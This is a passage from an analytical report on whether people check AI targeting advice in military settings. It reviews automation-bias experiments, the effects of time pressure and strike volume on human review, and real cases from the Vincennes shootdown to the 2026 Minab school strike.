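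One difference does look like a product of military education. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, while the description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. In this experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were relying on a description that was unrelated to accuracy. Soldiers who take such claims seriously need test reports that are honest and up to date.

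The cadets also do not represent the people who now use these systems. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A sergeant who has reviewed drone video for ten years may be either more or less likely than a cadet to follow the machine.

### What the 45 percent counts

Kahn and colleagues count failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion. They found it in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups and concluded that the cadets' training had not made them more willing to accept good advice. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

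A bigger problem is that the 45 percent seems to include rounds in which the participant was right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. According to the paper, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, advice contradicts the first answer in about half of all rounds, however skilled the participant is. That would leave roughly 780 rounds for the civilians and 260 for the cadets. The reported totals are twice as large and match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

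If so, equal percentages can result from quite different behaviour. Suppose first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in the practice rounds. Of about 258 correct recommendations to cadets, 199 would have matched their first answers and 59 would have corrected a wrong one. The cadets switched in about 29 rounds with correct advice, so they would have accepted about half of the corrections. The same calculation for the civilians gives 382 corrections and 78 acceptances, or one in five. These estimates are rough, because the paper doesn't report how accurate first answers were in these rounds, and a modest change in that figure would change the result a good deal. But it remains possible that the cadets were better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

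The same counting method undermines the finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. People usually kept their first answer, which counted as aversion if the AI was right and as a correct rejection if it was wrong. Aversion was therefore bound to be more common, whatever participants thought of algorithms.

### With and without the evidence in view

People followed the machine most often in an experiment that removed the evidence before they had to decide. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 students and then 423 online participants act as drone operators. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol that meant "enemy" or "civilian ally". One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants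 had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Although it had introduced itself as fallible, the students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when it disagreed, and the online group 67.3 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 percent in their first answers to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than chance.

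The robot's appearance made little difference. The students gave way as often to a projection as to a life-sized machine with a moving face. In the online version, participants gave way in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain device that showed its answers in a text box, only a few percentage points less than with the talking versions. This makes the result more relevant to military software, which rarely has a face.

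Participants were selective about when they gave way, though. Students who switched had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who held firm, and people in both experiments switched more often when their first answer had been wrong. The online group also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. A student who was right 72 percent of the time should have deferred to any independent adviser that was right more often. The robot was not, so participants relied on it too much, but nothing in the task revealed this to them. Holbrook and colleagues included no human adviser, so some of the "overtrust in AI" may be an ordinary willingness to take a second opinion when unsure. They also say that the task was not meant to resemble military target identification. It tests memory for a symbol, and studying the returned picture could not have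 helped.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an Australian experiment that is much closer to the work of a gunner with a detector. Eighty-one cadets and trainee officers from all three Australian services watched video through the sight of a simulated remote weapon while protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each saw 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past. They could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Clips had correct labels, incorrect labels or no labels, and the labels were in the style of a commercial vision system.

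The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people relied on what they saw for themselves. Participants could watch the stranger directly for the whole clip, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. The labels also named objects, but the decision depended on the stranger's intent, and the briefing had stressed that civilians in the area carried weapons.

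The published coefficients suggest that participants were not very reliable at judging the clips by eye. Read as an ordinary logit model (a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome), they imply that in the sharper clips of a stranger leaving a cabin, participants decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when he had a rifle but only 29 percent when he had a camera, so they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many errors in those clips but did not noticeably do so. In the clips of someone walking past, participants were right about 95 percent of the time, so labels could hardly have helped.

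With only 81 participants, a finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out an effect large enough to matter in combat. Participants made the correct decision in about 70 percent of the sharper cabin clips. Given the margin of error, correct labels could have raised that to 78 percent or lowered it to 61 percent. In the blurrier cabin clips, the figure with correct labels could be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent. A collapse like the one in the robot study is therefore unlikely, at least for the sharper footage, but a change of eight or ten percentage points, about the size of the difference between West Point cadets and civilians, could easily have gone undetected.

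The closest result to a label effect was probably due to chance. In the blurrier cabin clips, participants seem to have done worse without labels, which would make sense if people turn to labels when they can't see well. But judging by the same coefficients, incorrect labels helped at least as much as correct ones.

### Advice from software or from an intelligence officer

In a targeting cell, the person who approves a strike often works from a summary, without a live view of the target. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested this situation with a detailed replica of a targeting interface that the Israeli military had used. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprints the paper's abstract, the two experiments involved a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The paper reports strong algorithm aversion,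 especially when expected civilian harm was high.

Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar and one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. He writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, and complains that legal scholars have repeated the opposite assumption so often that it is becoming conventional wisdom.

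He is right that the assumption needed testing, and this is the only one of the five studies to use serving personnel and an interface modelled on a real one. But it measures something narrower than "aversion" suggests. The project's web page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the question as whether people defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts. Such an experiment can show which source people prefer, but not whether they catch wrong recommendations from either.

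Suppose, to use invented figures, that officers approve 60 percent of the strikes that software recommends and 70 percent of those that analysts recommend, and that they approve wrong recommendations as readily as right ones. The experiment would show aversion to the algorithm, yet the officers would still approve 60 percent of the software's wrong targets. Preferring the human source is a mistake only if the software is at least as accurate. Likewise, raising approval of the software's recommendations to match the analysts' is an improvement only if the extra approvals go to sound targets. Experiments on explanation displays have found that explanations can also raise acceptance of bad advice.

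A preference for human advice in grave decisions fits other evidence. The civilians in Horowitz and Kahn's study also switched their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers on ethical dilemmas in the military, found that people who received a robot's advice often questioned its right to give any. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. No one in the robot group said they had followed the advice blindly, though few people would describe themselves that way. That study was about moral judgement, however, and a person who won't let a computer decide whether a strike is justified may still accept its identification of a vehicle as a launcher.

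### Why the results differ

| Study | What participants could check | What they knew about reliability | When the advice came | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Aircraft features, some hidden | Adviser well tested or still in training | After a first answer | 23% switched |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same | The same | After a first answer | Wrong advice misled about 8% of cadets and 18% of civilians |
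| Holbrook and colleagues | Nothing but memory | Robot said it was fallible | After a first answer | 58% and 67% gave way when it disagreed |
| Dobos and colleagues | Continuous video | Labels might be wrong | During the decision | No significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence about the target | More or less detail about the information | Before any decision | Fewer approvals for software than for people |

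The percentages have different denominators (the second row, for example, is a percentage of rounds, not people), so readers can't use the table to rank the groups by how trusting they were, but it does help narrow down the explanations.

Being able to check the machine's answer against the evidence seems to matter most. In both the robot study and the Australian one, participants had heard that the machine could be wrong. Those who could still see the evidence largely ignored the machine, while those who could not mostly deferred to it. The two studies also differed in other respects, including military training and whether the machine spoke, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of being able to check. But the aircraft experiments also suggest that it matters, since participants there switched more in the rounds with hidden features, and the robot study found that people deferred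 more when they were less sure. As with the threat scores at the simulated checkpoint, people tend to rely on a detector most when the image is poor, which is also when it is least reliable.

Shereshevsky argues that people become reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. High stakes can't be enough on their own, because Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and most still deferred to the machine. Whether the machine advises attacking or holding fire may matter more. In both robot experiments, participants deferred less often when they had first identified civilians and the robot said "enemy" than when they had first identified enemies and the robot said "civilian". The Israeli personnel were most wary of the software when a strike would cause the most collateral damage. Both results suggest that people resist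 a machine's advice to attack more than its advice to hold fire, which would help protect against false alarms but less against a system that wrongly clears a real launcher.

Information about reliability had mixed effects. People followed the robot despite a general warning. The Australians also received a general warning, but because every participant got it, it's unclear whether it led them to ignore their labels. The West Point cadets did respond to a statement about testing. A cadet can act on "extensively tested" by switching more readily, whereas "may be wrong" is true of every adviser and doesn't help anyone tell when the adviser is wrong.

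When the label appears probably matters too, although none of these experiments varied it. People who have already committed to an answer can compare the advice with it and have a reason to defend it. In most military systems the label comes first. The Maven screen, for example, shows an analyst a yellow box and a class name before she has formed an opinion. An experiment that asks for a first answer may therefore underestimate the label's influence, and it can't detect whether reading a label leads people to see what it describes. The Australian experiment showed labels from the start and found no clear influence, but it had only 81 participants and used a moving, close-up view.

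### Silent detectors, long shifts and real strikes

None of the five studies measured omission errors. The advisers in the aircraft and robot experiments never failed to flag a target while indicating that nothing was wrong. When no advice came in the aircraft task, participants couldn't change their answer, which Kahn and colleagues list as a limitation. The Australian clips without labels come closer, but they had no overlay at all. A proper test would label the cars, the building and two of the three people in view, leave the third, a man with a rifle, without a label, and record how many gunners overlooked him.

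The sessions were also short. Participants made ten or twelve decisions each, and the median cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, too little time to get tired or to grow used to a system that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Advice that is wrong half the time lets an experimenter observe many errors in a few minutes, but it can't reproduce the trust of an analyst who has approved a thousand correct boxes over several days. Targets were common too. In the robot study, half of the symbols in every series meant "enemy", while an analyst looking for launchers may see hundreds of tractors before the first launcher.

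No one could die in these experiments or face an investigation afterwards, which could bias the results in either direction. Officers who know that researchers are recording their choices may take more care than they would at the end of a night shift. A gunner whose colleagues are in real danger might fire on a "rifle" label that he would question in a laboratory.

The participants also decided alone, whereas an analyst in a headquarters works under procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that these procedures may instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would look like automation bias in the records, even though the people who wrote the procedures caused them. An analyst whose commander expects fifty approvals an hour may also approve a doubtful label without trusting the software.

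## What time pressure and target volume do to human review

An analyst who has to approve fifty targets an hour has 72 seconds for each. People call this time pressure, but they also use the term for a gunner with three seconds to decide, an analyst in the twelfth hour of watching an empty road, and a crew that believes a missile is on its way. These situations weaken checking in different ways, so an experiment on one may reveal little about the others.

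### Deadlines, queues, long watches and danger

A short deadline cuts off the search for evidence. A reviewer checking the label "launcher" tends to look first at what stands out, such as the vehicle's length, and only later at the details that distinguish a launcher from a heavy truck, such as the number of axles. With three seconds, the reviewer never gets to those details and decides from the label and a first impression that the label has already influenced.

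When detections queue for review, every minute spent on one delays all those behind it, even if no single decision has a deadline. An analyst who needs 40 seconds per detection on average can check 90 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and checking times vary at random, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) hours. With 60 arrivals an hour, that is 1/30 of an hour, or two minutes. With 85, it is 12 minutes, even though the analyst can still keep up. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 8 kilometres in that time. With 100, the backlog grows throughout the shift.

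If a reviewer cuts each check from 40 seconds to 30, the delay at 85 arrivals an hour falls from 12 minutes to under two. Everyone waiting for a decision notices the shorter delay, but nobody notices that she spent less time looking unless a strike goes wrong.

Long watches are difficult because too little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to a House subcommittee, describes analysts typically spending sixteen-hour days on drone video when Maven began, but gives no figures for what they missed.

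A detector relieves the analyst of only part of this watch. She must still search hours of dull video for rare events if she is also responsible for what the detector misses. If she instead receives alerts from forty feeds at once, she no longer has to keep a long watch, but she has a queue of alerts to review.

Danger changes how bad each error seems. Suppose nine in ten people who approach a checkpoint are civilians, and a gunner considers killing a civilian as bad as failing to stop an attacker. Under signal detection theory, he should fire only if the evidence favours "attacker" by more than 9 to 1. If fear makes a missed attacker seem three times worse, the threshold falls to 3 to 1. He will then shoot more civilians, even if he sees as well as before. Fear can also narrow his attention to whatever frightens him, so that he notices less.

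People under stress don't necessarily follow an automated system. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes was under extreme stress in 1988 when it rejected its combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner.

### Why deadlines can raise or lower reliance

Experiments on short deadlines disagree about whether they make people rely more on machines. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite Rice and colleagues (2008) for greater dependence on automation under time limits, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) for less. They conclude that the effect may depend on the task. (The aircraft task given to civilians and West Point cadets can't settle this, because every round with advice had a time limit.)

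The time needed to verify the advice could explain both results. A gunner might recognise a tank in a second and a half, and need another second to read the detector's label and compare it with what he sees. With five seconds he does both, but with two he skips the label, so the deadline lowers his reliance on the detector. An analyst might need two minutes to compare a long vehicle in the snow with a thermal image and an earlier satellite pass. With only ten seconds, she can't check the label and must either accept it or guess, so her reliance probably rises. In both cases, people use whatever is quickest. An experiment could test this explanation by varying the deadline and the checking time separately.

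Relying more on the detector is sometimes reasonable, because it may well be more accurate than an analyst who has had only a ten-second look. Following its label is a mistake when the detector is performing badly, and the analyst may not have time to find that out.

### Pathologists with a detector and a time limit

Rosbach and colleagues recently tested these questions by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 microscope images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate in view. In each round, half of the images had a time limit.

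The AI detector marked each cell as tumour or non-tumour and calculated the percentage of tumour cells from the counts. The researchers trained it on one set of breast cancer images but drew the test images from three sets, including one of colorectal cancer. It was highly accurate on about half of the test images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the experts faced errors caused by real distribution shift rather than errors invented for the study.

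An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure, because a standard DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. The researchers recorded automation bias when an expert's unaided first estimate was correct, the AI was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was wrong too. This happened in about 7 percent of all AI-assisted estimates, so the rate among estimates made with wrong advice must have been higher.

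Automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure, but it was more severe, meaning that the wrong estimates were further from the truth. The explanation lies in how much weight people gave the advice. The researchers describe the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate,

where w is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Take an image with 30 percent tumour cells, which an expert judges correctly and the AI puts at 10 percent. If w is 0.4, the final estimate is 22 percent. If a time limit raises w to 0.6, it is 18 percent. Both answers are on the wrong side of 25, so each counts as one case of automation bias, but the error has grown from 8 points to 12.

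Across all the images, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Its influence grew under time pressure, though the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more. Rosbach and colleagues call this influence *anchoring*, which means giving too much weight to the first information one receives. But they note that giving advice about half the weight is generally rational when it is well intentioned and independent. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and offset some of the harm from the time limit, so part of their extra reliance was sensible.

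The finding on frequency is weaker than it sounds. If every expert completed every image, there were 560 assisted estimates and about 39 cases of automation bias, or roughly 20 in each time condition. With so few cases, an increase from 7 to 10 percent could easily have gone unnoticed. The experts also always did the round with AI second, and none repeated the task without it. Judgements of tumour percentage are known to vary a good deal, so an expert who estimates 27 percent one day and 23 percent two weeks later may have crossed the cut-off without any influence from the AI.

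The AI's estimates were also hard to check. Counting the cells by hand is more accurate than estimating by eye, but it takes too long for routine work, so an expert who doubted the AI's figure could do little except estimate again by eye. A deadline would probably increase reliance on the AI in those conditions. The closest military equivalent is counting the armoured vehicles in a crowded depot. Checking whether one box contains a tank is usually much faster, so the pathology result may not apply there.

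Experts relied less on the AI if they had more years of practice or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Confidence in the assisted estimates, however, rose with reliance on the AI. An analyst's confidence after reading a label is therefore poor evidence that she has checked it.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck 1,000 or more targets with the help of MSS in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, ten times as many as they could have struck before MSS, according to CSIS. Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

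The table shows how much review time each target could get if ten reviewers were always on duty and did nothing else. The staffing is invented. The bottom row multiplies the first day's rate by five, because an anonymous NGA official said language models had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

| Targets in 24 hours | Reviewer-minutes per target | Minutes each, if two people review every target |
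|---|---|---|
| 100 (a tenth of the first day's rate) | 144 | 72 |
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 42 | 21 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 (five times the first day's rate) | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Planners had prepared many of the targets in Iran before the war, and reviewers could have studied those for weeks, so these figures don't estimate how long anyone spent on a target. The White House count includes 1,450 industrial targets, which could have been prepared early because factories don't move. But a file prepared early can go out of date, as seems to have happened with the school in Minab that US forces bombed on the first day of the war.

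For targets found during the fighting, the average may overstate the time available for each review. Reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject. If they examine three candidates for every target struck, 14.4 minutes per target becomes 4.8 minutes per candidate. Work also arrives unevenly. If half of the day's 1,000 targets reach the reviewers within six hours, each of those gets 7.2 reviewer-minutes.

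How much a high strike rate harms review depends on what reviewers still have to establish when a target reaches them. Even 4.8 minutes is plenty of time to decide whether a box contains a tank, but it is a short time to find out whether people are sheltering in the building next door.

### Where the saved time goes

CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* summarises the argument of these systems' supporters that AI can reduce the mental burden on staff and let them respond faster. A half-hour review is too slow for a launcher that moves every twenty minutes. Speed can prevent some errors as well as cause them, because a shorter delay leaves less time for civilians to arrive after the sensor has recorded the scene.

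Reviewers can use the time they save on easy targets for hard ones. Ten reviewers have a total of 14,400 minutes in a day. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are simple and take five minutes each, the other 200 can have 52 minutes each. But it is difficult to know which 200 need the extra time. A convincing look-alike seems easy, so it is likely to get the five-minute review.

Up to a point, software can also speed up targeting without shortening human analysis. Former Maven head Drew Cukor's estimate was that of every 100 minutes spent on a target under the old system, 97 went to gathering data and 3 to analysis. If software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes, the whole job takes 10 minutes, including the same 3 minutes of analysis. The staff could double the analysis to 6 minutes and still work almost eight times as fast as before.

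Eliminating data gathering would make the work at most 100 ÷ 3, or about 33, times as fast. The NGA official's two increases multiply to a fiftyfold increase, which leaves 2 minutes per target. If Cukor's split is roughly right, and "speed" means staff time per target, any increase beyond 33 times has to come from less human analysis. Both figures come from loose remarks, and handing some analysis to software may be worthwhile for a chore like counting trucks, but it still reduces human review.

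Commanders decide whether to use the saved time for more careful checks or for more strikes. The tenfold rise in first-day strikes suggests that much of it went to more strikes, although a large war plan would have called for many anyway. The supply of candidate targets no longer limits the pace much. Klare reports that Maven can review damage assessments after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes.

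Officials also tend to describe success in terms of volume and speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement he said the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. He defines neither measure, but the first presumably refers to steps that the software performs, since a process that takes seconds can hardly include a careful human review.

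Critics expect human review to become a formality. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned of this in an interview quoted by Klare. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that people who review AI decisions are known to rubber-stamp them. Both base their argument on automation bias in general, not on data about how often reviewers in the Iran war rejected AI recommendations.

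### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for review time comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published accounts from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to these accounts, officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Later retellings have been less precise. For example, the online magazine Responsible Statecraft wrote of "a few seconds of rubber-stamping".

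The Israeli military rejected the report and said that its analysts examine targets independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide, citing 2024 reporting by journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept.

That explanation doesn't rule out short reviews. Commanders could have accepted a low confidence level, which gives officers more names to review, and officers could also have spent 20 seconds on each name. Records of when officers opened and approved each file could show how long the reviews took, but outsiders have only the competing accounts.

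The 20-second figure is also weak evidence about computer vision, because Lavender worked mainly by searching databases of suspected combatants, not by finding objects in images. An analyst can't tell from a photograph that a man belongs to an armed group, so checking that label would mean reading the intelligence behind it, which takes far longer than 20 seconds. An analyst checking an object detector's output could use the same 20 seconds to reject a cloud labelled "bus", but perhaps not a tractor under a tarpaulin labelled "artillery".

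### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon.

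Two of the organisations represented had published their positions in June. Amnesty International (2026) and its co-signatories want companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, partly because AI increases the speed and scale of attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it. If that is right, giving reviewers more time would only partly help, because they would still not know how much to trust the labels.

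Others accept the technology and focus on the person's judgement. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that "the standard that matters" is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon's directive uses nearly the same words. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the directive never defines those words, and asks Congress to require that operators have enough time and information to exercise real judgement.

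In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for legislators to ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Stanley's statement to Congress in May leaves several of the most basic ones unanswered. It gives the number of targets struck and the number of MSS users, but not how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how many targets they rejected.

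## Failures in operations, from 1988 to 2026

Without published rejection rates, outsiders learn about human review mainly from strikes that went wrong. These cases are a skewed sample, because investigators examine strikes that kill the wrong people but not the bad detections that analysts delete. The cases can show how a series of checks fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

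### Two radar precedents

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. The plane was climbing and its transponder was sending a civilian code, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

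A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's statements with the data the ship had recorded. The sensor and software had worked, but the crew had misread the output. The inquiry concluded that stress and a strong expectation of attack may have led people to distort the readings without realising it. The display made such errors easier because the large screens showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude. To know whether it was climbing, someone had to read the altitude off a small screen at least twice.

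During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for a friendly identification signal, found none and fired, killing both airmen. According to the British inquiry, the software's criteria for this class of missile were too broad, the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had poor communications with units that might have corrected the classification. Ten days later, the Patriot system misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the resulting launch killed the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

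Teaching crews to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew needed to trust theirs more.

### Barisha, Syria, 2019

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound, and the people monitoring it missed the vehicle. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that a Maven model detected it. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

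As far as anyone has shown, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. The failure was in judging that vehicle to be a threat. The label gave no information about who was inside, and nobody has published what else the commander knew, whether he saw video of the vehicle, or how long anyone had watched it before the helicopters fired.

Without the detection, the three men might have driven past unnoticed, though on another night the same kind of alert could have saved soldiers from a car bomb. A detector that finds more vehicles gives a commander more decisions to make about them. Here the decision came during a raid, when an unknown car nearby would have looked dangerous to almost anyone.

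The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public broadcaster, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, with Manson's book, so Barakat could not have asked about it when he made his claim. The book is still the only source for the account of the detection.

### Somalia before and after Maven

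Manson also reported that Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi's investigation, which the casualty monitor Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, found that civilian deaths in Somalia rose afterwards. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

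That conclusion counts against claims of a benefit, but it is much harder to show that the software caused the rise in deaths. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command announced 35 strikes that year, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. More strikes tend to kill more civilians, whatever software the analysts use.

In an invented example, 20 strikes kill four civilians in the year before a force adopts new targeting software, and 60 strikes kill nine in the year after. Deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.20 to 0.15. Neither figure alone measures the software's effect on civilian deaths, because finding targets faster may be one reason the force strikes more often. If so, some of the extra deaths are due to the software, even though each strike kills slightly fewer civilians on average.

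A large effect in either direction also seems doubtful, given what is known about the early models. Developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, and they labelled clouds as school buses. Analysts may well have ignored much of their output. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, which suggests that practice there was looser with or without AI.

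A fair test would compare civilian deaths in strikes where analysts used a Maven detection with deaths in strikes where they did not, for similar targets in the same months. This would require the military's own records, and Shabibi writes that even the number of strikes Maven supported in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US officials cited in *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) said the bombing campaign began at 9.45 that morning local time. The provincial governor said the school was struck an hour later, while a teacher who survived put the first explosion at about 11.16. By then the school had announced it was closing and was phoning parents, many of whom had half an hour's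 notice or less. Some children were still waiting to be picked up.

Airwars (2026) made the most careful count and has identified at least 157 of the dead by name. It found that 123 of them were children, none older than 13, and at least 95 other people were wounded. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April, Minab county's prosecutor gave a total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

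Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and some Western publications still use similar totals. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, gives "nearly 200". The lower figures are more credible because researchers have matched them to names and Iranian officials had little to gain from reducing their own count.

### How the record went out of date

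The missiles seem to have hit the building the Americans had chosen, but the Americans were wrong about its use. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed the provisional finding to The Washington Post (2026) the same day. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, CNN) adds that Central Command had created the target coordinates from old information while attacking a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

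Satellite images from 2013 show the Minab school and the military base in one compound. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the Pentagon's records on foreign military sites, continued to label the school building as a legitimate military target, according to Just Security.

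The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official target database and the note never reached commanders (summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The imagery in use at the time of the strike was seven years old.

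The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. There were signs of trouble before Minab. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

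A list like this goes out of date faster than one might expect. If only 1 percent of the buildings on it change their use each year, about 7 percent (1 − 0.99⁷) will have changed after seven years, or 68 buildings on a list of 1,000 targets. The 1 percent is invented, and few of the 68 would have become schools. But repeated reviews will not find the changes if every reviewer opens the same old entry and photograph, so five such reviews add little to the first.

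### The checks that could have caught it

Planners had chosen the Minab compound in advance, so they had far more time than a targeting cell has for a launcher it finds during a battle. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual checks on such a target, based on interviews with former military leaders. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck each target, and if they notice an anomaly they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one at Minab.

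This arrangement is weak because the comparison happens only if a reviewer already suspects something. A reviewer whose file describes a naval base will look at a recent photograph of a walled compound and see what could be a naval base. The reviewer can tell that the fence is new only by looking at an older picture as well. Running the comparison on every planned target would remove the need for suspicion, but it would still miss some changes, especially ones as small as a fence.

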